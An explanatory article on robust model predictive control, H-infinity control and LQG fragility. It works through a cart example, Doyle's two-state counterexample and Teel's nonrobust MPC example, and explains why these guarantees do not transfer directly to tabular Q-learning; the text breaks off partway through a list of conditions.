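# Robust model predictive control and H-infinity control: what they guarantee under model uncertainty, and why they do not carry over directly to tabular reinforcement learning

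## Controllers, model error and tables of states: the background

H-infinity control and robust model predictive control (robust MPC) are methods from control theory for designing controllers that stay safe when the model of the system is wrong by a bounded amount. H-infinity control limits how strongly disturbances affect the quantities that matter. Robust MPC keeps the system within fixed limits for every disturbance in a given set. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, also deals with systems that are not known exactly, and its simplest form stores what it learns in a table. The guarantees of the two control methods do not carry over directly to this tabular form. A very small example is enough to introduce most of the ideas needed to explain why.

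### A cart on a track

A cart stands on a track at a distance x from a mark. At every step a controller measures x and moves the cart by an amount u, and then wind or a slope moves it by a further amount w:

x⁺ = x + u + w

Here x⁺ is the position at the next step. The cart is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state, x, is the information about the present that is relevant to its future. The controller chooses the input u. The designer knows in advance only that the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. Leaving out w gives the nominal model, x⁺ = x + u.

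Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl use this same plant in the second edition of their textbook *Model Predictive Control* to show what feedback is for. From x = 1, the three inputs that minimise a sum of squared positions and inputs under the nominal model are −8/13, −3/13 and −1/13, which would bring the cart to 1/13. If the controller applies these inputs in open loop, without measuring the cart's position again, the cart ends at about 3.08 when w is +1 at every step and at about −2.92 when w is −1 at every step. The gap is 6, and each further step adds 2.

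The same calculation can also give rules instead of numbers: u = −(8/13)x with three steps to go, −(3/5)x with two and −(1/2)x with one. A controller that follows such rules measures x at each step, and engineers call the plant and controller together a closed loop. Without a disturbance, the cart moves exactly as before. Under the two extreme disturbances, the gap after three steps is now 3.4. For longer horizons the coefficient approaches 0.618, and under the fixed rule u = −0.618x the gap g follows g⁺ = 0.382g + 2, so it settles at 2/0.618, about 3.24, however long the cart runs. The calculation behind these rules ignored the disturbance, so the improvement comes entirely from measuring x and reacting to it.

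### Three meanings of "safe"

Control engineers often mean stability. Take the rule u = −kx, where k is the controller's gain. The closed loop is then x⁺ = (1 − k)x + w. Without disturbance the distance to the mark changes by the factor |1 − k| at each step, so the cart returns to the mark if k lies between 0 and 2. Above 2 the controller overcorrects and every swing is larger than the last. With a disturbance of at most 1, repeated substitution gives a bound on the position after n steps:

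|xₙ| ≤ |1 − k|ⁿ |x₀| + 1/(1 − |1 − k|)

The part that depends on the starting point fades, and the part that remains depends only on the size of the disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this property, which is called input-to-state stability. For k = 0.618 the remaining part is 1.618. For a weaker controller with k = 0.1 it is 10. The system is still stable, but the controller is of little use on a short track.

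"Safe" can also mean that the state never leaves an allowed region. If the track ends 1.5 from the mark on either side, x must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, and this requirement is called a constraint. With k = 0.618, a cart that starts at the mark and meets w = 1 three times in a row moves to 1, then 1.38, then 1.53, so it leaves the track even though the loop is stable. With k = 1 the closed loop is x⁺ = w, so a cart that starts on the track then stays within 1 of the mark.

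Checking the constraint only at the present moment is not enough either. Suppose the motor can move the cart by at most 0.5 per step. A cart at the mark satisfies the constraint, but if w stays at 1, the position grows by at least 0.5 per step under any controller, and the cart violates the constraint within four steps. Schoellig and colleagues write that safety in this sense requires a set of states from which the constraints hold at all future times. If the constraints must hold under every allowed disturbance, the set is called a robust invariant set. For k = 1 and a strong enough motor, the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set.

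All this depends on w being bounded. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, arbitrarily large values have some small probability, and Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl note that no controller can then ensure the usual constraints for every disturbance sequence. The designer can only keep them with a stated probability. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places this guarantee between hard constraints, which always hold, and a weaker level at which the method only encourages the system to respect its limits.

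The common meaning of "safe" in reinforcement learning, that the expected cost stays low, belongs to that weaker level. The designer assigns a cost to each violation and requires the average total over many runs to stay below a limit. This average can be low even if some runs go very badly, and an example with the cart will show how much this meaning can differ from the others.

### Three ways to describe a wrong model

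A guarantee "under model uncertainty" covers a set of plants or disturbances that the designer specifies in advance. The simplest way to describe the uncertainty is as a bounded vector added to the state, which is w in the cart's equation. Schoellig and colleagues use w to represent both external disturbances and model errors.

Another description of model error keeps the form of the model but lets some of its parameters vary within a range. For example, the motor may be weaker or stronger than specified, so that x⁺ = x + bu with b somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Under u = −x the closed loop is x⁺ = (1 − b)x, and the distance to the mark at least halves at every step for every b in the range. The same error can be written in the additive form by setting w = (b − 1)u, but then w is bounded only if u is. If |u| is at most 2, |w| is at most 1, and from that bound alone the designer can conclude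 only that the cart ends up within 1 of the mark, although every plant in the range brings it to the mark itself. The additive bound is weaker because it omits the fact that the error shrinks along with the input.

Sometimes even the form of the model is in doubt. The cart may have a flexible frame, or the motor may respond with a delay, and Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl mention fast dynamics that engineers leave out to keep the model simple. The designer then treats w as the output of an unknown system in the loop that takes x as its input and can have memory and delays. The designer assumes only a bound on this system's gain, which is the largest possible ratio of the size of w to the size of x, where size means the square root of a signal's energy.

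Under u = −0.618x, the cart remains stable for any unknown system with a gain below 0.618, including systems with delays. The limit cannot be higher, because if the unknown system multiplies x by 0.618, the disturbance cancels the correction and the cart stays where it is. The small-gain theorem shows that the limit is no lower. As *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024) states it, the loop is stable for all unknown systems with gain up to δ exactly when the known part amplifies signals by less than 1/δ. The known part here, from w to x, has an H-infinity norm (its largest amplification) of 1/0.618, which is less than 1/δ for any δ below 0.618.

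This generality makes the controller conservative. A set that contains every system up to a certain gain includes models of arbitrarily large order, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* point out. An engineer who is unsure only about the strength of the motor has to protect the cart against all of them, so the controller gives up performance to cover plants that cannot occur. The size of this loss is harder to determine. *System Level Synthesis* (2019) describes less conservative methods than the small-gain approach as computationally intractable, though good heuristics exist, and reports no known results that bound the loss in terms of the size of the model error. Such a bound would be very useful when learning a model from data, since the error then depends on how much data there is.

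### Tables of states

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. The next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which control engineers call a controller. Its value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with a reward n steps ahead multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

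The values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state that any available action gives. This defines one equation for each state. When the probabilities are known, a computer can solve the equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

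The cart becomes a finite MDP if one cuts the track into three cells, −1, 0 and 1, with a drop beyond each end. An action moves the cart one cell to the left or right, or leaves it alone. The disturbance is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Every move costs 1 (a reward of −1), falling off costs 10 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Consider the policy that always heads back to the middle. Since cells −1 and 1 mirror each other, two equations suffice:

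V(0) = 0.9 [0.8 V(0) + 0.2 V(1)]

V(1) = −1 + 0.9 [0.8 V(0) + 0.2 V(1)]

They give V(0) = −1.8 and V(1) = −2.8. From cell 1, leaving the cart alone for one step and then returning to the policy would be worth −3.18, and moving outwards would be worth −10.25. Both are worse than V(1), so the policy's values solve the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal. It also never lets the cart fall, because from the middle the disturbance can push the cart by only one cell.

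With a penalty for falling of 5 instead of 10, the optimal policy is never to move the cart. Its values are −1.45 in the middle and −2.25 at either end, better than the −1.8 and −2.8 from heading back to the middle. Under this policy the cart is certain to fall eventually, after 20 steps on average if it starts in the middle. The policy minimises the expected discounted cost, but a designer who chose a penalty of 5 to mean "never fall" would get a controller that lets the cart fall. Heading back to the middle is optimal only if the penalty is at least about 6.2.

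These sums used the transition probabilities. Tabular reinforcement learning does without them. The learner keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, changes one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

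The bracket is the difference between what just happened and what the table predicted, and α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose every entry starts at zero and the cart is in cell 1, so all three actions look equally good. If the learner tries the outward move and the cart falls, the reward is −11, and with α = 0.5 the entry drops from 0 to −5.5. The learner is now less likely to repeat the move, but the cart has already fallen. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values assumes that the learner tries every action in every state again and again, including the outward move from cell 1.

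Tables can also grow too large. In a finite MDP the Bellman equation involves only finite sums, and Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, note that the computation grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. But if the states come from a fine grid over a continuous space, their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. For example, a drone's position, orientation and velocities are described by twelve numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten cells gives a trillion states.

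### Two notations and one question

Vernade and colleagues compare the notation of the two fields. In control, the next state is a function of state and action, with a disturbance added, whereas in reinforcement learning it is drawn from a probability distribution.

| | Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | s′ = f(s, a) + w | s′ ~ p(· \| s, a) |
| What the designer chooses | controller | policy |
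| Aim | low cost, often zero at a target state | high reward |
| Usual way to describe what is unknown | a set that contains w or the true plant | probabilities, often to be learned |

One can often translate between them. For the cart on three cells, the probability of reaching s′ is the probability that w equals s′ − (s + a), as long as the cart stays on the track. The translation can lose information, though. A control engineer who writes only that w lies between −1 and 1 has specified which next states are possible but not how often they occur. Computing an average requires those frequencies, while a guarantee for every disturbance requires only a list of what is possible, provided that list is complete.

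According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning developed around simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without serious consequences, and its researchers look mostly for optimal policies. Control engineers work on physical plants and put stability before optimality, partly because some optimal controllers, including LQG controllers, can become unstable when the model is only slightly wrong.

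According to Brunke and colleagues, robust control methods such as H-infinity design guarantee stability for all errors within a known bound, but are largely limited to plants with a linear nominal model. Robust MPC also guarantees that the state and input stay within their limits. Its common tube-based form needs a nominal model, a known bound on the error and a feedback rule that keeps the true state near the planned one. Both methods are [robust only to the errors that the designer specified](), as Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl caution about their own controllers. Model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, needs no knowledge of the dynamics, and Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

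A learner with an empty table has no nominal model, no bound on the model's error and no fallback feedback rule. It may not be able to get them without first doing the damage they are meant to prevent. They may also not mean the same thing for a list of states as for a position on a track. If they do not, a substitute is needed, such as a robust MDP, which uses a set of transition probability tables instead of a single one.

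## Counterexamples: optimal controllers undone by small model errors

In the 1970s, control engineers learned that some LQG controllers tolerate little model error, and in the early 2000s Andrew Teel and his colleagues found a similar weakness in nonlinear MPC. H-infinity control and robust MPC both address this problem.

### Two design studies

LQG control combines two optimal parts, a Kalman filter and an LQR controller. The filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements. The controller, which minimises a quadratic cost like the one used for the cart, acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

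Safonov and Fan (1997), in an editorial on the history of stability margins, describe an early application of LQG control to a realistic problem. In a classified study by the company Systems Control, an LQG controller for the Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations with moderately rough seas. The account rests on later comments by Michael Athans, a consultant on the study. The simulations were also nonlinear, so the error in the linear model may have been large.

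In the other case, which is public, Athans, Castanon and colleagues designed a controller for a fighter aircraft. They concluded in *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft* (1977) that engineers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques to modify the design based on 'pure' theory". Their controller was adaptive and used several models of the aircraft at once, so LQG theory may not explain all of its problems. Safonov and Fan nevertheless attribute both disappointments to designers paying too little attention to how much model error the closed loop could tolerate.

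### What LQR guarantees

Suppose the real plant responds m times as strongly to the input as the model predicts. The gain margin is the range of m around 1 for which the closed loop stays stable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees of a sine wave's cycle, the loop can have before it becomes unstable.

If the controller measures the whole state, the margins are large. According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that LQR controllers tolerate a 50% reduction (6 decibels) or any increase in gain in all inputs at once. A year later, Safonov and Athans showed that they also tolerate a phase shift of 60 degrees in each input.

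For a plant with one input, both numbers follow from one inequality. Cut the loop at the plant's input and send in a sine wave of frequency ω. It comes back multiplied by −L(iω), where L(iω) is a complex number whose size gives the amplification and whose angle gives the phase shift. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the wave returns exactly as it left and keeps itself going, so the loop is on the edge of instability. An LQR controller always satisfies

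|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1

which means that L never comes closer than 1 to the point −1. A change of gain by m brings the loop to the edge only if L = −1/m at some frequency. For every m above 1/2, the point −1/m lies less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot be there. For the phase margin, take a frequency at which L has size 1. Since L is also at least 1 away from −1, the angle between them is at least 60 degrees, the angle of an equilateral triangle.

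The infinite upper limit on these margins requires a controller that acts continuously. The cart moves in steps, so under its LQR rule u = −0.618x it becomes unstable when the motor is more than about 3.24 times as strong as in the model. With several inputs, the margins also depend on how the inputs are weighted in the cost. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) point out in *Beyond inherent robustness* that no fixed margin holds for linear-quadratic controllers in general, though one does in special cases such as a single input or diagonal weights.

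### Doyle's example

In practice a controller seldom measures the whole state. In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, showed with a plant of only two states that the margins can disappear once a Kalman filter supplies the estimate. With a dot for the rate of change, the plant is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller receives only y, which contains measurement noise v of intensity 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ and enters both states. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², integrated over time. The designer assumes m = 1.

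If the controller could measure both states, the optimal rule would be u = −f(x₁ + x₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q). To test stability, one looks for motions proportional to eˢᵗ, which die out if s has a negative real part. Here s must satisfy

s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0

and both roots have negative real parts exactly when m is above 2/f. Since f is larger than 4 for every positive q, the plant can lose half of its gain or gain any amount, as the theorem promises.

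With only y available, the Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The plant and the filter together have four states, and their equation for s is

(s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1) + (m − 1)df(2s − 1) = 0

When m = 1, the last term vanishes. The remaining factors belong to the controller and the filter, and each is stable on its own. When m differs from 1, the filter mispredicts the effect of the input, and both gains, d and f, multiply the error.

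If all roots have negative real parts, the polynomial is a product of factors s + a and s² + bs + c with positive a, b and c, so all its coefficients are positive. Only two coefficients contain m. For stability, both must be positive:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

Solving for m gives

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both limits approach 1 as d and f grow. For d = f = 100 (q = σ = 9,600), a plant gain 0.01% too high makes the loop unstable. Engineers at the time often raised q and σ hoping to make a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive.

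Small weights do not make the design robust. As q and σ approach zero, d and f approach 4, and the two conditions hold only for gains between 0.875 and 1.0625. No choice of q and σ gives a wider interval. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the true range is narrower. For q = σ = 1, a complete stability test gives a range of 0.92 to 1.06, and few engineers know a plant's gain that precisely.

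### How much the noise model matters

The plant is not especially hard to control. A conventional PID controller, which responds to y, its integral and its rate of change, can stabilise it for every gain above a third of the nominal one. The optimal controller's sensitivity to model errors comes from the filter, and in particular from the assumption that the same disturbance enters both states.

If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters only the second state, where the input also acts, the margins are hardly better for σ = 1, but they now improve as σ grows. The table gives the range of m for which the loop is stable, with q = 1 for the LQR and LQG designs.

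| Design | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | no limit |
| LQG, disturbance in both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQG, disturbance in second state only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| LQG, disturbance in second state only, σ = 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit |

With a large enough σ, the LQG controller almost recovers the margins of LQR, and Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise for this purpose. This may partly explain why LQG-like designs often work in practice, since engineers adjust the noise model until the closed loop behaves well. But a σ of one million no longer describes the real disturbance. It makes the filter weight the measurements more and the model less, so the controller is no longer optimal for the noise that actually occurs.

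The example rules out a general guarantee for LQG controllers but does not show that all of them are fragile, so the designer has to check the margins of each design. H-infinity control instead builds a bound on the model error into the design problem.

### A nonlinear MPC controller with no margin at all

MPC can also keep the state and input within limits, but *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that this guarantee relates to a particular model of the environment. Stability can depend on the model just as strongly. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives examples of MPC controllers that stabilise the nominal model but fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier conference paper from the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained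 model predictive control* (2003), traces such failures to limits on the state, or to a short horizon combined with a terminal constraint (a requirement on where the plan must end).

An example by Teel, a member of the group, is small enough to work through. The state has two coordinates, |x| is its distance from the origin, and the input u lies between −1 and 1:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u)

x₂⁺ = |x|u

The controller plans two steps ahead, and its plan must end at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the only such plan is to apply u = 1, which sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to the state's current distance from the origin, and then u = 0, which sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the optimal plan is to apply u = 0 immediately. From (1, 1), the nominal model therefore moves to (0, √2) and then to (0, 0). It reaches the origin within two steps from any starting point.

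If a disturbance adds a tiny amount δ to x₁ at every step, the state after the first step is (δ, √2) instead of (0, √2). Since x₁ is not zero, the controller applies u = 1 again, and the state moves to (δ, √(2 + δ²)). The same happens at every later step, so the state never gets closer to the origin than √2 and slowly drifts away. A sensor error has a similar effect. If x₁ is zero but the sensor always reports a tiny nonzero value, the state stays at (0, √2) forever. Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes the general form of this failure, in which arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state a fixed distance from the point the controller was supposed to stabilise.

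The controller fails because the control input jumps from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 1 at every other value of x₁, however small. The optimal cost of the plan, V(x), jumps there too, and the usual stability proof for MPC relies on V being a Lyapunov function, which means that it falls at every step until the state reaches its target. If the stage cost is |x|² + u², V falls from 5 at (1, 1) to 2 at (0, √2) in the first step. But if a disturbance moves the state to (δ, √2) instead, V is slightly more than 5, so the whole decrease is lost however small δ is.

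If V were continuous, a small enough disturbance could raise it only a little, and V would still fall whenever the state is far enough from the target. Grimm and colleagues proved that continuity of either V or the control rule guarantees some robustness.

### When ordinary MPC tolerates small errors

Engineers call a controller inherently robust if it tolerates small disturbances although its design ignores them. Many MPC controllers have this property. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost and limits given by linear inequalities is robust in this sense. For nonlinear models they prove it under the following conditions:

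- The model and the costs are continuous, and the input is bounded.
- The plan must end in a region around the target, and this region consists of all states whose terminal cost is below some positive level.
- Inside the region, a known feedback rule lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of each step.
- There are no hard limits on the state. The designer replaces them with penalties.

The proof compares the new plan with the remainder of the old one. Take the old plan without its first input, and add one step of the known feedback rule at the end. In the nominal model this sequence ends inside the terminal region, with some distance to its edge. A small disturbance shifts the end point only slightly, because the model is continuous, so the sequence still ends in the region and costs only slightly more than predicted. The optimal new plan is at least as good. In the short version of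 the proof by Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, this gives

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|) + β(|e|)

Here e stands for the disturbance and measurement errors, and α and β are increasing functions that are zero at zero. When the state is far from the target, the α term outweighs the β term and V falls. The closed loop is therefore input-to-state stable, like the cart under u = −0.618x.

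In Teel's example, the terminal region is a single point. A disturbance of any size makes the old plan miss it, so the comparison fails at the start.

The proof does not require V or the control rule to be continuous everywhere. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) studies a plant with x₁⁺ = x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, which only a discontinuous rule can stabilise. The controller uses a three-step plan that must end exactly at the origin, and V jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. The controller is still robust because, after one step, the nominal state is always in a set that does not touch this curve, and the gap between them grows with distance from the origin. Teel's controller, by contrast, moves the state exactly onto the line where V jumps. A discontinuity is therefore dangerous only if the closed loop comes close to it at states far from the target.

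Robustness also does not require the computer to find the best plan, which it often cannot do in time for a nonlinear model. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright proved robustness for controllers that use any allowed plan meeting certain cost conditions, and Allan and colleagues strengthened the result. According to Rawlings, the inputs can include on-off switches, provided the controller can stabilise the plant near the target without them. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) gives conditions for robustness when controllers minimise an economic cost instead of the distance to a target.

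Some model errors, such as a wrong value for the strength of the cart's motor, have no effect when the input is zero and need not prevent the state from converging to its target. Kuntz and Rawlings study the example x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, with inputs between −1 and 1, a two-step plan and a terminal region from −1 to 1. MPC then applies u = −0.6x, cut off at the input limits, and the cart converges to the target for every θ between −1 and 7/3. The motor's actual strength can therefore range from almost zero to more than three times its nominal value. Above 7/3, the cart overshoots and keeps swinging around the target, but the input limits keep the swings bounded. Below −1, the motor pushes the wrong way and the cart moves ever further from the target. Kuntz and Rawlings also prove convergence to the target for small errors in a wider class of plants, provided that the target remains a steady state,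 the cost is quadratic and the model is differentiable.

### What "small" leaves open

Inherent robustness mainly concerns stability. If the track has hard ends and a disturbance pushes the cart past one of them, a planning problem that forbids such positions has no solution, and the controller has no input to apply. Allan and colleagues therefore penalize positions beyond the limits instead of forbidding them. The controller then keeps the cart within the limits when possible and still has a plan otherwise, but it no longer guarantees that the cart stays on the track. Pannocchia and colleagues allow hard limits on the state, but they need an additional assumption about how the set of allowed plans changes with the state.

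The theorems also guarantee only that some positive disturbance bound exists, without giving a useful value for it. For the cart, one can find the bound by hand. With the correct motor strength, the controller of Kuntz and Rawlings can find a plan whenever the cart is within 3 of the mark. A disturbance of at most 1 never pushes the cart out of this range, because the motor can move it back by 1 per step. If the disturbance w is 1.1 at every step, a cart that starts at the mark passes 3 after 16 steps, and the controller can no longer find a plan. This calculation is much harder for a plant with many states. Robust MPC instead starts from a stated disturbance bound and tightens the limits on the plan to allow for it.

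## Proofs for H-infinity control: a bound on how far disturbances are amplified

In Doyle's LQG example, a tiny error in the plant's gain made the loop unstable because the filter and the controller both amplified the error. H-infinity control limits such amplification directly. The designer calculates the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance and looks for a controller that keeps this factor small. The small-gain theorem, from the 1960s, then uses the factor to define a set of plants for which the loop is stable.

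### The H-infinity norm

Take a stable linear system at rest, with input w and output z. Write ‖w‖ for the size of w, so that ‖w‖² is its energy, the sum or integral of w² over all time. The H-infinity norm is the smallest number γ for which

‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖

holds for every w with finite energy.

A sine wave of frequency ω leaves the system at the same frequency with its amplitude multiplied by a factor |T(iω)|, and engineers also define the norm as the peak of this factor over all frequencies. The two definitions agree. The energy of a signal is the sum of the energies of its frequency components, and the system multiplies each of these by at most the square of the peak, so ‖z‖/‖w‖ cannot exceed the peak. A long enough burst of a sine wave near the peak frequency brings the ratio arbitrarily close to the peak. If w and z each consist of several signals, the factor at each frequency is the largest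 amplification over all combinations of inputs. LQG control instead minimises an average over frequencies, for a disturbance whose spectrum the designer knows.

Computing a peak requires a search. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, use a test for one value of γ at a time. For ẋ = Ax + Bw and z = Cx, the norm is below γ exactly when the matrix

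[ A  γ⁻²BBᵀ ]
[ −CᵀC  −Aᵀ ]

has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. For ẋ = −x + w and z = x, the eigenvalues are ±√(1 − 1/γ²). They are real and nonzero exactly when γ is above 1, so the norm is 1. For larger systems, a computer repeats the test with higher or lower values of γ until it has the norm to the desired accuracy.

### The small-gain theorem

Apkarian and Noll (2017), in *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved*, trace the subject to the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966. Suppose the controlled system turns w into z with a gain of at most γ, and an unknown system Δ, which represents the model error, turns z back into w with a gain of at most δ. If d is any further disturbance, then w = Δz + d. Up to any time N, the sizes of the signals satisfy

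‖w‖ ≤ δ‖z‖ + ‖d‖ ≤ δγ‖w‖ + ‖d‖

If δγ is below 1, it follows that

‖w‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − δγ)

This bound is the same for every N, so w has finite energy whenever d does, and the loop is stable. The proof has to measure energy only up to time N because the total energy of w might be infinite. This works because neither system's output depends on future inputs. The proof otherwise uses only the gain of Δ, so the model error can be nonlinear or vary with time.

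If Δ can be any system with a gain up to δ, the condition is also necessary. Suppose the controlled system amplifies some sine wave by 1/δ. Some Δ in the set then scales the wave by δ and shifts its phase so that it returns exactly as it left, and the oscillation never dies out. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) describes this necessity as what robust control added to the small-gain methods of the 1960s. A controller that achieves the norm γ thus keeps the loop stable for every model error with a gain below 1/γ, and the controller with the smallest γ tolerates the largest set of such errors.

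Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) took the step from analysis to design. The methods that led to LQG assume a known disturbance spectrum, but in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. Zames gives the example of audio equipment, where the disturbance may be a narrow-band signal anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Gains also suit the study of model error because the gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their gains, while the quadratic norm of LQG is hard to estimate for systems in series.

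Doyle recalls that the methods were developed mainly to guarantee stability under model error, and less to handle worst-case disturbances. He writes, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Real noise seldom concentrates at the one frequency where the loop is weakest, and Doyle concedes that designing for such noise would seem misguided if it did not let engineers treat noise and model error together.

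### The smallest gain for the cart

For the cart x⁺ = x + u + w, let the output be z = (x, u), so that large inputs count as well as large distances from the mark. Consider the rule u = −kx. If k is between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a constant one. It holds the cart at w/k while the input settles at −w, so the gain is

γ(k) = √(1 + 1/k²)

If k is between 1 and 2, the controller overcorrects, the worst disturbance changes sign at every step, and the gain is √(1 + k²)/(2 − k). The first expression falls as k grows and the second rises, so the gain is smallest at k = 1, where it is √2, or about 1.41. With k = 1, the controller is u = −x and the closed loop is x⁺ = w, so the total of x² + u² is exactly twice the total of w² for any disturbance, which proves that the gain is √2.

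| | LQR, u = −0.618x | H-infinity, u = −x |
|---|---|---|
| Peak gain from w to (x, u) | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Gain for a disturbance that alternates in sign | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| Total of x² + u² after a unit impulse | 1.618 | 2 |
| Gain of the model error below which the loop is stable | 0.526 | 0.707 |
| Motor strength at which the loop becomes unstable (model = 1) | 3.24 | 2 |

The limits on the model error are the inverses of the peak gains, and simple plants show that these limits are sharp. If the real plant is x⁺ = 1.447x + 0.724u, the model error has a gain of 0.526, and the LQR rule leaves the cart where it is. On the same plant, u = −x moves the cart 28% closer to the mark at each step. The nearest plant on which u = −x fails is x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.5u, with a model error of 0.707.

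The H-infinity controller has a larger margin, but its quadratic cost is 24% higher than LQR's, both for a single unit push and for random noise that is independent from step to step. The LQR controller also amplifies disturbances less when they oscillate with a period of less than about 6.7 steps, and it tolerates a stronger motor than the H-infinity controller does. The H-infinity controller is more robust against errors measured by their combined gain from x and u, but not against every kind of error.

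### Control as a game

A controller with memory or a nonlinear rule cannot bring the cart's gain below √2 either. The proof treats control as a game. One player chooses u, and an opponent who sees x and u chooses w. The score is the total of x² + u² − γ²w². If the first player can keep the score at or below zero when the cart starts at rest on the mark, the gain is at most γ.

Suppose that best play by both sides from position x leads to the score Px². Then

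Px² = min_u max_w [ x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)² ]

If P is greater than γ², the opponent can raise the score without limit by choosing a large enough w. If P is below γ², the best w is P(x + u)/(γ² − P) and the best input is u = −(P − 1)x. Substituting both gives

P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1)

This is the Riccati equation for the cart. When γ is very large, the penalty on disturbances is too high for the opponent to gain by using them, the right-hand side is 1, and P is 1.618. The rule is then u = −0.618x, which is the LQR controller. For γ = 2, P is 1.758 and the rule is u = −0.758x. As γ² falls towards 2, P rises towards 2 and the rule approaches u = −x.

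The opponent wins if γ is smaller, for example if γ² = 1.9. The coefficient of x² in the score, calculated backwards from the end of a finite game, is 1 with one step to go, 1.679 with two and 1.935 with three. The last value exceeds γ², so with four steps to go the opponent can push the cart off the mark and make the score as high as they like. The calculation allows any choice of u, so no controller achieves this γ.

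For plants with several states, the same idea leads to a matrix equation. Write the plant in continuous time as ẋ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, and let the energy of z be the sum of the energies of C₁x and u. The Riccati equation is

AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0

Doyle and colleagues differentiate xᵀXx along the trajectory, use this equation to replace some of the terms, and complete the square. If the state starts and ends at zero, integration gives

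‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² = ‖u + B₂ᵀXx‖² − γ²‖w − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx‖²

The input u = −B₂ᵀXx makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is never positive, so ‖z‖ is at most γ‖w‖. The second term is zero when w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx, which is the opponent's best play. This argument requires the equation to have a suitable solution. In particular, X must be positive semidefinite, since otherwise the same rule does not stabilise the plant. In LQR control the corresponding equation has such a solution under mild conditions, but here its existence depends on γ. When the states form a finite table, the same contest is a Markov game.

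### Noisy measurements and two Riccati equations

When the controller does not measure the whole state, the problem is much harder. Doyle gave the first general solution in lecture notes in 1984. He described all stabilising controllers by a free parameter, turned the design into an approximation problem and solved that with a method by Keith Glover. According to Doyle and colleagues, the procedure needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers with many states.

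The 1989 paper reduced this to two Riccati equations of the same size as the plant. The first is the equation for X above. The second concerns the estimate of the state from the measurement y, which is C₂x plus noise:

AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0

Under the paper's standard assumptions, a stabilising controller with a norm below γ exists exactly when three conditions hold:

- The first equation has a stabilising solution X that is positive semidefinite.
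- The second equation has such a solution Y.
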